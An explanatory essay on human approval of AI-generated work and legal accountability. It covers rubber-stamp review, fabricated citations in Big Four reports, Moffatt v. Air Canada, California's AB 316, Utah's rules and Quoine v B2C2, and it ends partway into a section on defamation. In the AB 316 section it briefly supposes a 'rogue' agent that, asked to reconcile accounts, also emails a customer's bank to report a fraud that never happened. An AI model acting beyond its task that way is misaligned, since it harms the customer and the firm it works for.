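# Human Approval and Accountability for AI-Generated Work Issued in a Firm's Name

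## What a human approval step is and what it is for

A human approval step is a point in a firm's work at which a particular person, the approver, must accept something an AI system has produced before the firm releases it or acts on it. The firm is the deployer, because it uses the AI system in its own work, and the company that made the system is the developer. Firms place these steps before consulting reports, court filings, software, advice to customers and decisions about individuals, and a growing share of what approvers review is largely machine-made. In audit, for example, EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms (with Deloitte, KPMG and PwC), puts more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data through its audit platform every year. In April 2026 EY gave part of that work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy (Alkan, *Audit's not so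 secret agents*, 2026). EY calls this arrangement "human-led, agent-operated".

How much the human leads depends on what the approver does. In substantive review, the approver checks the work and understands it well enough to reject or correct it. Accepting the work without that check and understanding is token approval, or rubber-stamping. Both can leave the same record of a name, a date and the word "approved".

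### A report with an invented source

Suppose a city hires a consulting firm to advise on electrifying its buses. The firm's AI system drafts a sixty-page report, and an analyst spends two days editing it, mostly for style. A partner reads the summary, skims the rest and clicks "approve", and the report goes out under the firm's name. The city relies on it and orders 200 buses. Eight months later, a city engineer looks for the study behind the report's estimate of battery replacement costs and finds that the AI system made the study up. The real cost is about double the estimate.

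The case is imaginary, but similar ones have happened. Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent academic work (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). A document from the Australian Department of Finance shows that the client had ordered an independent assurance review, so it was largely paying for the firm's word. By July 2026, all of the Big Four had published work with errors of this kind. PwC was the last, with four Middle East reports full of fake footnotes, one of which had a web address that still contained a ChatGPT tag (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*).

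Abdul Ghani, in *AI content review is crucial* (2026), thinks someone almost certainly reviewed these reports before they went out, and that the reviewers were looking for the mistakes people make, such as a wrong calculation or a misread table, rather than for sources that do not exist. Ghani is inferring this from outside the firms. KPMG took its report down while it investigated how it was produced, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. But Ghani also describes an error that a reviewer could have caught by reading two pages of the report, without looking up a source. A report that EY Canada withdrew put the whole market for loyalty points at just over $200 billion in its summary, with 30 to 50 percent of the points unused, and a few pages later put the unused points alone above $200 billion.

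### Responsible, accountable, liable

An approval step can secure responsibility, accountability or liability without securing the other two. In the bus example, people will say that the partner was responsible, that the firm is accountable and that somebody must be liable, and they will often use these words interchangeably.

A person is responsible for an outcome if others can fairly credit or blame them for it. This usually requires some control over the outcome and some knowledge of the situation. The partner had at least formal control and could have refused to release the report. The partner did not know that the study was fictitious, but could have asked the analyst to produce it, which would have taken ten minutes, so it seems fair to blame the partner for not asking. If the firm sent the partner forty such reports every Friday, much of the blame would seem to shift to whoever set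 that number. Philosophers argue over whether a machine can cause harm for which no human meets the conditions of responsibility (a "responsibility gap"). The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system failure over which they had little control.

Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a superior, a professional body or a journalist, and the consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition, even if the forum never imposes any, because without it the actor is only providing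 information. He was writing about European Union institutions, but the actor in his definition need not be a public body. Our partner may have to answer to the firm's leadership, the city council and a disciplinary panel, each with its own standard of good conduct.

The definition excludes some things that firms call accountability. A note on the cover saying "prepared with the help of AI" is transparency, but it gives no particular forum the right to ask questions. Approval is also excluded, because it happens before release, while accountability in this sense concerns conduct that has already taken place. The two are still connected, because a partner who expects to face the council's questions has a reason to check the battery figure on Friday.

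The bus report also raises what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, because the analyst, the partner, the team that chose the AI system and the manager who set the deadline all contributed to it. A forum can avoid sorting out who did what by holding the whole organisation, or the person at the top, to account. Bovens considers it morally more adequate to judge each individual by what they contributed, which requires someone to find out what that was. An approval step offers a shortcut because the firm has already put one person's name on the report, but it selects that person by position rather than by contribution.

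Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone, pay a penalty or accept a sanction. It is easier to transfer or limit than responsibility. The consulting firm can insure against a claim by the city, try to cap the claim in the contract, or settle without anyone establishing whether the partner read page 41. If the firm pays but explains nothing, it has met a liability with very little accountability. A partner who loses a promotion after a difficult internal inquiry has been held accountable, but may not owe anyone money. An engineer who knew that the AI system invented sources and kept quiet is partly responsible, even if no forum ever questions the engineer about it.

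### Approving an item, a sample or a system

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for human approval and oversight, but it is too broad. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, applies the phrase to anyone who "directs, authorises or reviews" what an AI system does while it is running. That would seem to include someone who types the first instruction and then leaves. At least four arrangements are called human approval or oversight, and they put the human in very different positions.

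In the strict sense, an approval step means that a person must accept each report before it goes to a client, as the partner does in the bus example.

A firm might instead have the partner approve a sample. Say it issues 200 reports a year, four of them with a serious error, and the partner reads twenty at random. On average, 3.6 of the four bad reports will go out unread. Even a partner who never misses an error will find nothing wrong about two times in three, because all twenty reports will be sound. A firm can learn something about its process from a sample, especially a large one, but almost nothing about whether a particular report, such as the one the city received, is sound.

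Monitoring after release means issuing the work and then watching for complaints, corrections and changes in the error rate. The city's engineer did this for the bus report, unpaid and eight months late. Monitoring suits work whose mistakes are easy to reverse, such as a bookkeeping entry in the wrong category, but not a decision about two hundred buses.

Finally, an executive can own the whole AI system, which means deciding that it is fit for drafting reports, setting limits on its use and answering for how it performs. The FRC describes much of the work this owner would oversee. The firm certifies a tool for a particular use by testing it on ordinary and unusual cases, then monitors it and recertifies it when, for example, an update changes its performance. The owner may know the system's error rate better than any partner does without having opened the bus report.

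These arrangements can partly replace one another. The FRC accepts that lighter review may be appropriate for a tool that does consistently well in testing and has well-trained users. It adds that central testing gives less assurance when users write their own instructions to the tool, so review may need to be more extensive. This will often apply to consulting reports, because each client's question is new.

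Botkeeper, a company that sells accounting automation, went through nearly the whole range of human review. According to its founder, Enrico Palmerino, in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, a team at first reviewed every recommendation the software made. Later, people reviewed only transactions for which the software's confidence was below 99 percent, and from April 2024 there was no human in the loop. Palmerino says the software still works within many fixed limits. The middle stage deserves some suspicion because, unlike random sampling, it skips every mistake the software made with high confidence. In a written report, the same method might well miss a made-up study with a plausible title.

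### What the step should provide

There seem to be four reasons to have a person approve each item, and it helps to ask how many of them a given approval step serves.

The simplest purpose of an approval step is to give someone a chance to stop the work. Fieldguide, which makes audit software, built its product to wait until the user accepts or rejects what it proposes. This pause is useful only if the approver is able to say no, which may be difficult for a partner with forty reports to approve and clients waiting.

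The person approving the work should also understand it. The FRC asks for reviewers who are competent to spot deficiencies, who may need to form their own view to compare with the machine's output, and who know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In one of its examples, a tool summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor who reviews the summary has to read the minutes too. This is demanding and uses up some of the time the tool saved. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, found the same burden in interviews with 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The hard part was usually making a draft defensible enough to send to a client, which the researchers call "release work", rather than writing it. The interviews date from 2023 and the tools now write far better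 drafts, but someone still has to decide whether to stand behind them.

The client, the regulator or the court needs a person who can answer for the work. Under UK audit rules, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, "retain full responsibility for audit quality" (FRC, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet*). A regulator can assign this responsibility in advance, but no rule can give the responsible person knowledge of what the work contains.

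Finally, the approval step produces a record. In the board minutes example, the auditor notes on the audit file that they used the tool and how its output affected their further work and conclusions. A later reader can learn much more from such a note than from a ticked box.

On the Friday in question, the consulting firm had a button that could have stopped the report, a partner whose name was on the report, and a log of the approval, but whoever approved it did not understand it.

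### How far firms rely on it

Accounting firms have written human approval into policy. Sergio de la Fe of RSM, a large American firm, told Accounting Today in 2024 that the firm's written policy requires a human to review and approve every deliverable. The direct user checks AI output first, then a senior colleague, then a manager, director or partner. KPMG requires human review of any AI output that its staff apply to a business function, inside or outside the firm. KPMG (2026) reports that finance leaders strongly emphasize human-in-the-loop controls for almost all uses of AI. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* reports that the UK's accountancy bodies have issued a joint statement that AI tools do not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility.

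Firms seem to promise human review more consistently than they carry it out. OJ Laos, who runs the AI lab at the accounting firm Armanino, compared "human in the loop" to the words "all natural" on a label, because everyone claims it. Accounting Today's *Humans* cites a survey in which some respondents said that 20 percent or less of AI-generated content is checked before use. Gaetano's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (2026) reports another survey, in which 84 percent of executives trusted the accuracy of AI, yet more than a quarter said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. These figures don't show how often an approver had reviewed the faulty work and passed it. KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* predicts a gradual shift from human review towards automated controls as confidence in the models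 grows.

Whether that shift matters, and whether the step does much even now, depends on which of two questions one asks. The city's lawyers will ask whether anyone remains liable for the battery figure, and how the AI system's part in the report affects their claim. The other question is whether anyone at the firm could still exercise responsibility for the figure by understanding it, doubting it and keeping it from going out. The answer to that question could be no even if the firm pays the city in full.

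## Blaming the AI as a legal defence

If the city sues over its 200 buses, the consulting firm would have a poor defence in saying that its AI system invented the battery study, even though this is true. An AI system is not a legal person, so the city can't sue it and no court can make it pay. The report went out under the firm's name, which makes it the firm's statement regardless of who or what drafted it. The firm would still have issued the report if the system had emailed it to the city by itself, without the partner's approval.

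Attribution is the legal question of whose act or statement something is. Even if the work is attributed to the firm, the city would usually also have to show negligence, meaning that the firm failed to take reasonable care. Some rules instead impose strict liability, which does not depend on care. But a firm that wins on attribution never has to defend its own care, so blaming the AI would help defendants greatly if it worked. The best-known attempt to use this defence concerned a discount on two plane tickets.

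### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38.

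Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also linked to the correct page. Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia of up to $5,000 (McKeen, 2024, *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*). Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from written submissions.

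Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. Rivers observed that the airline did not explain why. In his view, the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission".

People now usually quote that phrase as the airline's own. A BBC article presented it that way, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduced the article as its example of a company trying the defence. The argument Rivers attributes to the airline is, if anything, odder than his paraphrase, because it would also have excused Air Canada for mistakes by its human staff, although employers have long been liable for what employees do in the course of their work. So in the most famous case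 of a firm blaming its AI, the firm may actually have been denying liability for anyone who speaks for it.

Rivers rejected the argument in a few sentences. The chatbot was interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or in a chat. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page. Rivers asked why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Finally, the airline relied on terms in its tariff but had not given the tribunal a copy of them.

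Moffatt still had to meet the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Most of these elements were easy to prove. An airline owes its customers a duty of care, the statement was wrong, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

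Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not identify anything in particular that it should have done. He had little information because the airline had not told him what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. The finding comes close to treating the wrong answer as proof of carelessness. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes the case as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. That may be reading a lot into a case where the defendant brought almost no evidence. An airline that brought test results and error logs might have been harder to find negligent.

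Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, which was meant to be the difference between what they had paid and what they would have paid at the bereavement rate of $380 each way, plus taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of ten dollars each, both at Moffatt's expense. On its own figures the damages should have been $670.88.)

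A small-claims decision carries little weight as precedent. Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because Rivers could decide who runs an airline's website without a theory of artificial intelligence.

### Statements and promises

A German appeal court has since reached the same conclusion in a case where the company had less excuse. Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot that falsely told visitors its two managing directors were specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer association sued for an order to stop the claims. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the website had advertised some current and former staff doctors as specialists but never the directors, so the false claim about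 them came only from the chatbot.

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm nevertheless treated the answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains. According to DLA Piper, the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held that the data behind its answers made no difference. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final.

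Nobody at Air Canada or Aesthetify approved their chatbots' answers, because the chatbots replied to visitors live, but both companies were still liable. A firm therefore can't avoid liability for a statement by leaving out the approval step.

Contract law reached a similar position before generative AI existed. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" (programs that act or respond without a person reviewing each step) to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise protects contracts made through such programs, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. These rules work well for an online shop that sells at prices its owner has set. They are harder to apply when a generative system offers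 terms that nobody set, because the outcome then depends mainly on whether the system's action is legally attributable to that person.

A Chinese case shows how attribution can fail. In June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. The app gave the address of a campus that did not exist and did not correct it when the user challenged it. Its output then promised compensation if the address was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, puts the promised sum at 100,000 yuan. The user sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan.

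The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that the AI lacked the legal status to make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The false address did not make the developer liable either. Liang explains that Chinese courts do not hold a provider liable for an error alone. The provider must also be at fault, such as by failing to warn users or to take reasonable technical precautions.

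Rivers and the Hangzhou judges both reasoned from the premise that an AI system is not a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the judges concluded that nobody had made the promise. They probably differed because the companies had set up their systems for different purposes. Air Canada put a chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares. The Hangzhou developer offered an app that would discuss almost anything, and offering damages was not part of the service. A promise also usually requires some intention to be bound, whereas a statement can mislead people without any intent.

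The consulting firm's battery estimate is much closer to Air Canada's fare information, because the city was paying for that kind of statement. A shop whose chatbot promises a refund that the shop's policy forbids is harder to classify. A court might well hold the shop to the promise, on the ground that customers reasonably expect its chatbot to speak for it.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

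California has written a version of Rivers's answer into law. Assembly Bill 316, by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from 1 January 2026. Under the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

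The section's definition of AI is not limited to chatbots. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the words "developed, modified, or used" cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it, even if that business can see little of how the model works. If the bus case arose in California, both the consulting firm and its AI developer would be covered. The section applies whether or not a person approved the output.

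The word "autonomously" refers to an argument about causation in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. A careless defendant is normally liable only for harm that the carelessness caused, and an independent event can break that causal link. If a mechanic botches a car's brakes and lightning then burns the car in its garage, the mechanic doesn't pay for the fire. The legislature worried that companies would present an AI system's output as a similarly independent event. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the last staff analysis of the bill, describes the bill's target as the claim that an AI's conduct was an "independent cause".

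The analysis describes a hypothetical company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, the company skips recommended safety checks and never properly tests the software on construction zones. A car using the software then reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates when it should stop, and badly injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the software accelerated the car on its own. The pedestrian still has to prove that the design or testing was faulty and that this led to the crash.

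Subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Listing causation as an affirmative defence is odd, since the plaintiff normally has to prove it. The consulting firm could contest causation by arguing that the city had already chosen those 200 buses and would have bought them whatever the report said. On comparative fault, it could argue that the AI developer or the city shares the blame. It could not ask a jury to assign a share of the fault to the AI system, which is not legally a person or entity.

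Foreseeability is harder to judge. A firm may not argue that its system acted on its own, but it may apparently argue that no reasonable firm would have expected a system with that test record to act as it did. Only the second argument is about the firm, but a competent lawyer could present the first as the second, and judges will have to tell them apart. The staff analysis doesn't help them much, because it says the bill "seeks to foreclose" the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, although the bill by then expressly allowed evidence on foreseeability. Where the two conflict, courts should follow the statute.

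None of this would protect the consulting firm. Invented sources are among the best-known failings of AI systems, and all of the Big Four had already published errors of this kind, so a firm in the same business could hardly claim that one was unforeseeable.

### The argument over the bill

The bill's sponsors were two child-safety groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Organization for Social Media Safety. They were thinking mainly of chatbots and social media, but their argument also applies to consulting reports. The Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, pointed out that an AI system has no insurance and no bank account. If companies could shift the blame to it, injured people would have no one to collect from, and the companies would have less reason to be careful.

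The sponsors also wanted the question settled quickly. They told legislators that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner store, and that half of California appeals take longer than about a year and a half. The letter to Newsom compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner can't blame the dog for a bite. The comparison was slightly ill-chosen, because a dog's owner in California is generally liable for a bite even without negligence, and opponents feared that the bill would impose the same kind of liability for AI.

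TechNet, a network of technology executives, made that objection. It argued that the bill would remove "foreseeability, design diligence, and user error" from the discussion and so risk strict liability for any harm associated with AI. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also raised a narrower concern, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. They understood the wish to stop defendants from absolving themselves by claiming that an AI acted autonomously, but they worried that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others.

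The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that a third opponent, the industry group Chamber of Progress, thought the bill put "the cart before the horse". The group complained that legislators were telling defendants what they could not argue before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs could sue. The complaint has some merit as a point about the sequence of lawmaking, but it is less clear what a defendant loses from that sequence. The committee's staff noted that no opponent had explained why a company should be able to escape liability by blaming its tool.

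AB 316 gives plaintiffs no new claim and doesn't relieve them of proving negligence where the law requires it, so the objection that it creates strict liability seems to be wrong about the final text. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill and would have liked the state to go further, also stressed that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

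The joint objection was better, and it largely succeeded. On 2 September 2025 the Senate added subdivision (c), which names causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, the same three subjects as the joint letter. The Children's Advocacy Institute, the bill's sponsor, told Newsom that the amendments had removed the opposition, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) still listed both groups as opposed on the day of the change. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

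### Utah's version

Utah had a rule of this kind about twenty months before California. It first took effect on 1 May 2024 and, after being repealed, re-enacted and renumbered, is now section 13-77-102 in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rule stops a company accused of breaking a consumer protection statute from defending itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

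Utah bars a broader argument than California does, because its rule doesn't mention autonomy. A defendant can't blame the AI as a defence, whether it acted alone or under close supervision. But Utah's rule applies much more narrowly than California's, covering only the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. It also defines generative AI as a system designed to simulate conversation with a consumer. Air Canada's chatbot might well have fitted that definition, but a system that drafts reports for a consulting firm probably would not. A city's claim for professional negligence is also not a consumer protection case.

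The same chapter of the code requires businesses, in some situations, to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. A business that does this clearly, from the start and throughout the conversation, is safe from enforcement over the disclosure rules. But it gets no protection for what the AI then tells the customer, such as a false claim about the price.

In 2026 Utah extended the idea to defamation. Under the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), in force since 6 May, using generative AI to create a communication is no defence to libel or slander. The person defamed must send a written notice before suing. If the publisher removes the content within ten days of receiving the notice, that person can recover only actual damages.

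### Did AB 316 change the law?

The people who worked on the bill mostly described it as restating existing law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection borrowed Rivers's word and wrote that the bill would codify the "obvious". Its staff did not believe that anyone had used the defence in California or that it was likely to succeed. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant anywhere who had won with it. Baker Botts calls the defence "always legally questionable". The tribunal in British Columbia and the court in Hamm both rejected it without such a statute.

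The California Legislature's final staff analysis is less consistent. It describes AI autonomy in one place as a defence that courts weigh case by case, and in another as legally untested. The second description fits the other evidence better, and the analysis itself calls AB 316 "largely preemptive". It adds that companies sued over AI have relied on other arguments, such as the First Amendment, the plaintiff's failure to prove negligence, and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The bill does not affect any of these arguments.

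Decisions under the new section are also hard to find. DLA Piper cited none in its June 2026 review of the field, and wrote that no American court appeared to have decided a case like Moffatt yet. Many suits were under way, including product liability claims against AI developers over mental health harms, and defamation claims. A court in one of these cases could be the first to decide how autonomy differs from unforeseeability.

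AB 316 seems to have changed very little for a firm that issues AI-generated work in its own name. The consulting firm would have lost the argument in 2025 too. The statute may save the city some legal fees, because the firm's lawyers can't spend a year arguing the point, and it may make a settlement more likely. However, the Senate's fiscal staff warned that removing a defence might help plaintiffs win and lead people to bring suits they otherwise wouldn't have. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the defence was worthless, but the staff were estimating the possible cost to the courts, and they called the amount unknown.

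The section could matter more as AI agents do more without instructions. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, but can sometimes escape liability when an employee acts well outside that scope. The Assembly privacy committee wondered whether the owners of a "rogue" AI would try the same argument. For example, a firm might tell an agent to reconcile its accounts, and the agent might also email a customer's bank to report a fraud that never happened. If a court treated the agent somewhat like an employee, the firm could argue that the agent had acted well outside its job. AB 316 probably rules this out, because the argument seems to add nothing to the defence the statute bars, that the AI acted autonomously. The statute might therefore decide a case that could otherwise have gone either way.

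Even then, the firm could defend its own conduct by showing how it had tested the agent, what limits it had set and what it knew about earlier mistakes. Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of this, including evidence of human oversight of high-stakes decisions. The approval step could therefore be evidence of whether the firm took care, even though it did not determine whose statement the bus report was. Testimony from a partner who skimmed sixty pages on a Friday would not help the firm.

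## When liability depends on what a person knew or did

The city could still lose even where a rule such as California's AB 316 stops the consulting firm from blaming its AI system, because many claims require proof that somebody was careless or knew something they should have acted on. No court treats an AI system as careless or knowing, so the city has to show fault in a person or in a decision the firm made. The approval step affects how easily the city can do that.

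### Negligence with and without an approver

To win in negligence, the city must prove a duty of care, a lack of reasonable care and a resulting loss, much as Moffatt did. The duty is easy to prove because courts, though reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, make an exception for clients who rely on professional advice. If the firm promised in the contract that a partner would review the report, sending it out unreviewed would also be a breach of contract, and the city wouldn't need to prove carelessness.

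Suppose first that nobody approved the report. The city can't blame an individual for a careless review, because nobody was required to do one. It has to argue that the firm was careless to release reports without requiring anyone to review them. American judges sometimes assess such decisions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Under this formula, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

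Suppose 2 percent of the firm's reports contain a serious error, and each of those errors costs a client $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 per report. If a day of checking sources costs $2,000 and catches half of these errors, it saves clients $50,000 per report on average, so a firm that skips it is careless. But if one in a hundred answers from a shop's chatbot is wrong and costs the customer $100, checking an answer saves at most $1 on average, which is less than an employee's time would cost. The shop should still test its chatbot, but it isn't careless merely because nobody approves each answer, so a customer who gets a wrong answer may have no claim in negligence.

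If a partner approved the work after a quick skim, the city can compare that review with what a competent partner would have done. It can also use vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit on the job. Partnership law does much the same for a partner who owns part of the firm. A careless partner therefore makes the city's case simpler. If no partner reviewed the work, the city has to criticise the firm's whole process, and the firm holds most of the evidence about it. Perversely, a firm that drops its approval step may be harder to sue than a firm that keeps a bad one.

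In both cases the carelessness must have made a difference. It did here, because anyone who looked for the battery study would have failed to find it. But suppose the study were real and the AI system had applied its figure to the wrong type of battery, an error most competent partners would miss. The firm could then admit that the partner skimmed the report but argue that careful reading would not have caught the error. If no one had approved the report, the two sides would have to argue about what an approver would have noticed.

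When a firm buys AI from a developer, the developer may also be a defendant. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, imagines a food manufacturer that buys AI software to run the machines that test its products. Human operators oversee the line and test some products by hand, but undercooked food gets through and makes customers sick. Courts have not yet settled how much care to expect from the company using such software and how much from its developer. The customers may also be unable to show why the system passed the food. Tschider would hold liable whoever was best placed to discover the danger, usually the developer. That seems right for a fault hidden inside the software. It is less convincing for the bus report, because the firm could have looked up the study and the developer could not have known that the firm was relying on it.

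### What approval does for the firm and to the approver

If the partner had opened the main sources, questioned the battery figure and kept notes, the firm might have defeated the negligence claim even if it was wrong about the batteries, because negligence law requires care rather than correct results. Token approval may instead be the city's best evidence against the firm.

The approver takes on some personal risk. Employees who commit a tort are usually liable themselves, along with their employer. Claimants seldom pursue them because the employer has more money, but they may do so if the employer becomes insolvent. In *Merrett v Babb*, an English case from 2001, an employed surveyor carelessly valued a house for a mortgage lender. The firm's owner later went bankrupt, and the trustee in bankruptcy cancelled the firm's insurance. The buyer sued the surveyor, who had signed the valuation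 personally, and a majority of the Court of Appeal held the surveyor liable. A partner who clicks a button in an internal system probably takes on less risk than a surveyor who signs a valuation, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

Human approval can also protect the AI developer, to a limited extent. Tschider describes how developers use contracts and manuals to assign users tasks, such as supervising the system, and then cite the users' failure to do them as a reason not to pay damages. Tesla's manual told drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel while its driver-assistance software steered, and the company blamed drivers for the crashes that followed. Tschider expected the lawsuits over these crashes to fail, but in August 2025 a Miami jury put a third of the blame for a fatal crash on Tesla and awarded about $243 million against it.

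### Whose knowledge counts when machines trade

Some claims and defences depend on what a party knew, which makes them difficult to apply when no human was involved at the time. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about thirteen cryptocurrency trades that software made around midnight on 19 April 2017.

Quoine ran a trading platform and placed most of the market-making orders on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords but overlooked this program, which lost access to outside prices. This left few orders on the platform. As a result, the platform's software treated two customers who were trading with borrowed Ether as unable to cover their loans, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer. That offer came from software run by B2C2, a trading firm, at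 about 10 bitcoin per Ether, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for Ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Singapore's courts may also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

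The majority looked instead at what the programmer had known. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed nearly all of its software, which was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. His intentions could therefore explain what the software did. The court asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. It would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. Boonen had chosen 10 bitcoin mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and also to give the software a price to use when the market was empty. The trial judge found that he never thought a trade at that price was a real possibility, so the defence failed. The majority also rejected it because the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave,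 not about a term of the contract.

Quoine had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. The majority thought this wholly artificial. The parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody could review a deal, and the court would not give them "another last look".

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have done roughly that. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances. At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", so anyone who saw the trades could tell that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. In effect, he would have judged the trades as if a person had been there to approve them, although the parties had chosen to trade without one and the majority held them to that choice. Mance's view gives the fairer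 result in this case, but the majority's is easier to apply to a market in which software makes thousands of trades an hour and has often resold the goods before anyone sees the trades.

An employee who had to accept each trade would have seen the price, and Quoine could have argued much more strongly that B2C2 knew. What a reviewer learns can therefore hurt the firm, so a cynical firm has a reason to prefer approvers who don't look. Courts partly address this by treating wilful blindness, or "shutting one's eyes to the obvious", as actual knowledge. But a partner with forty reports to approve may fail to look because there isn't time, and a court would probably not call that wilful.

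*Quoine* may not extend to generative AI. The trial judge expected the law to develop, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its developers' intentions won't explain why it offered a customer a particular price. A court might instead consider what the deployer's staff knew, since they wrote the system's instructions and read the complaints about it.

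### Defamation

American defamation law raises the same difficulty. A private person who sues over a false statement generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

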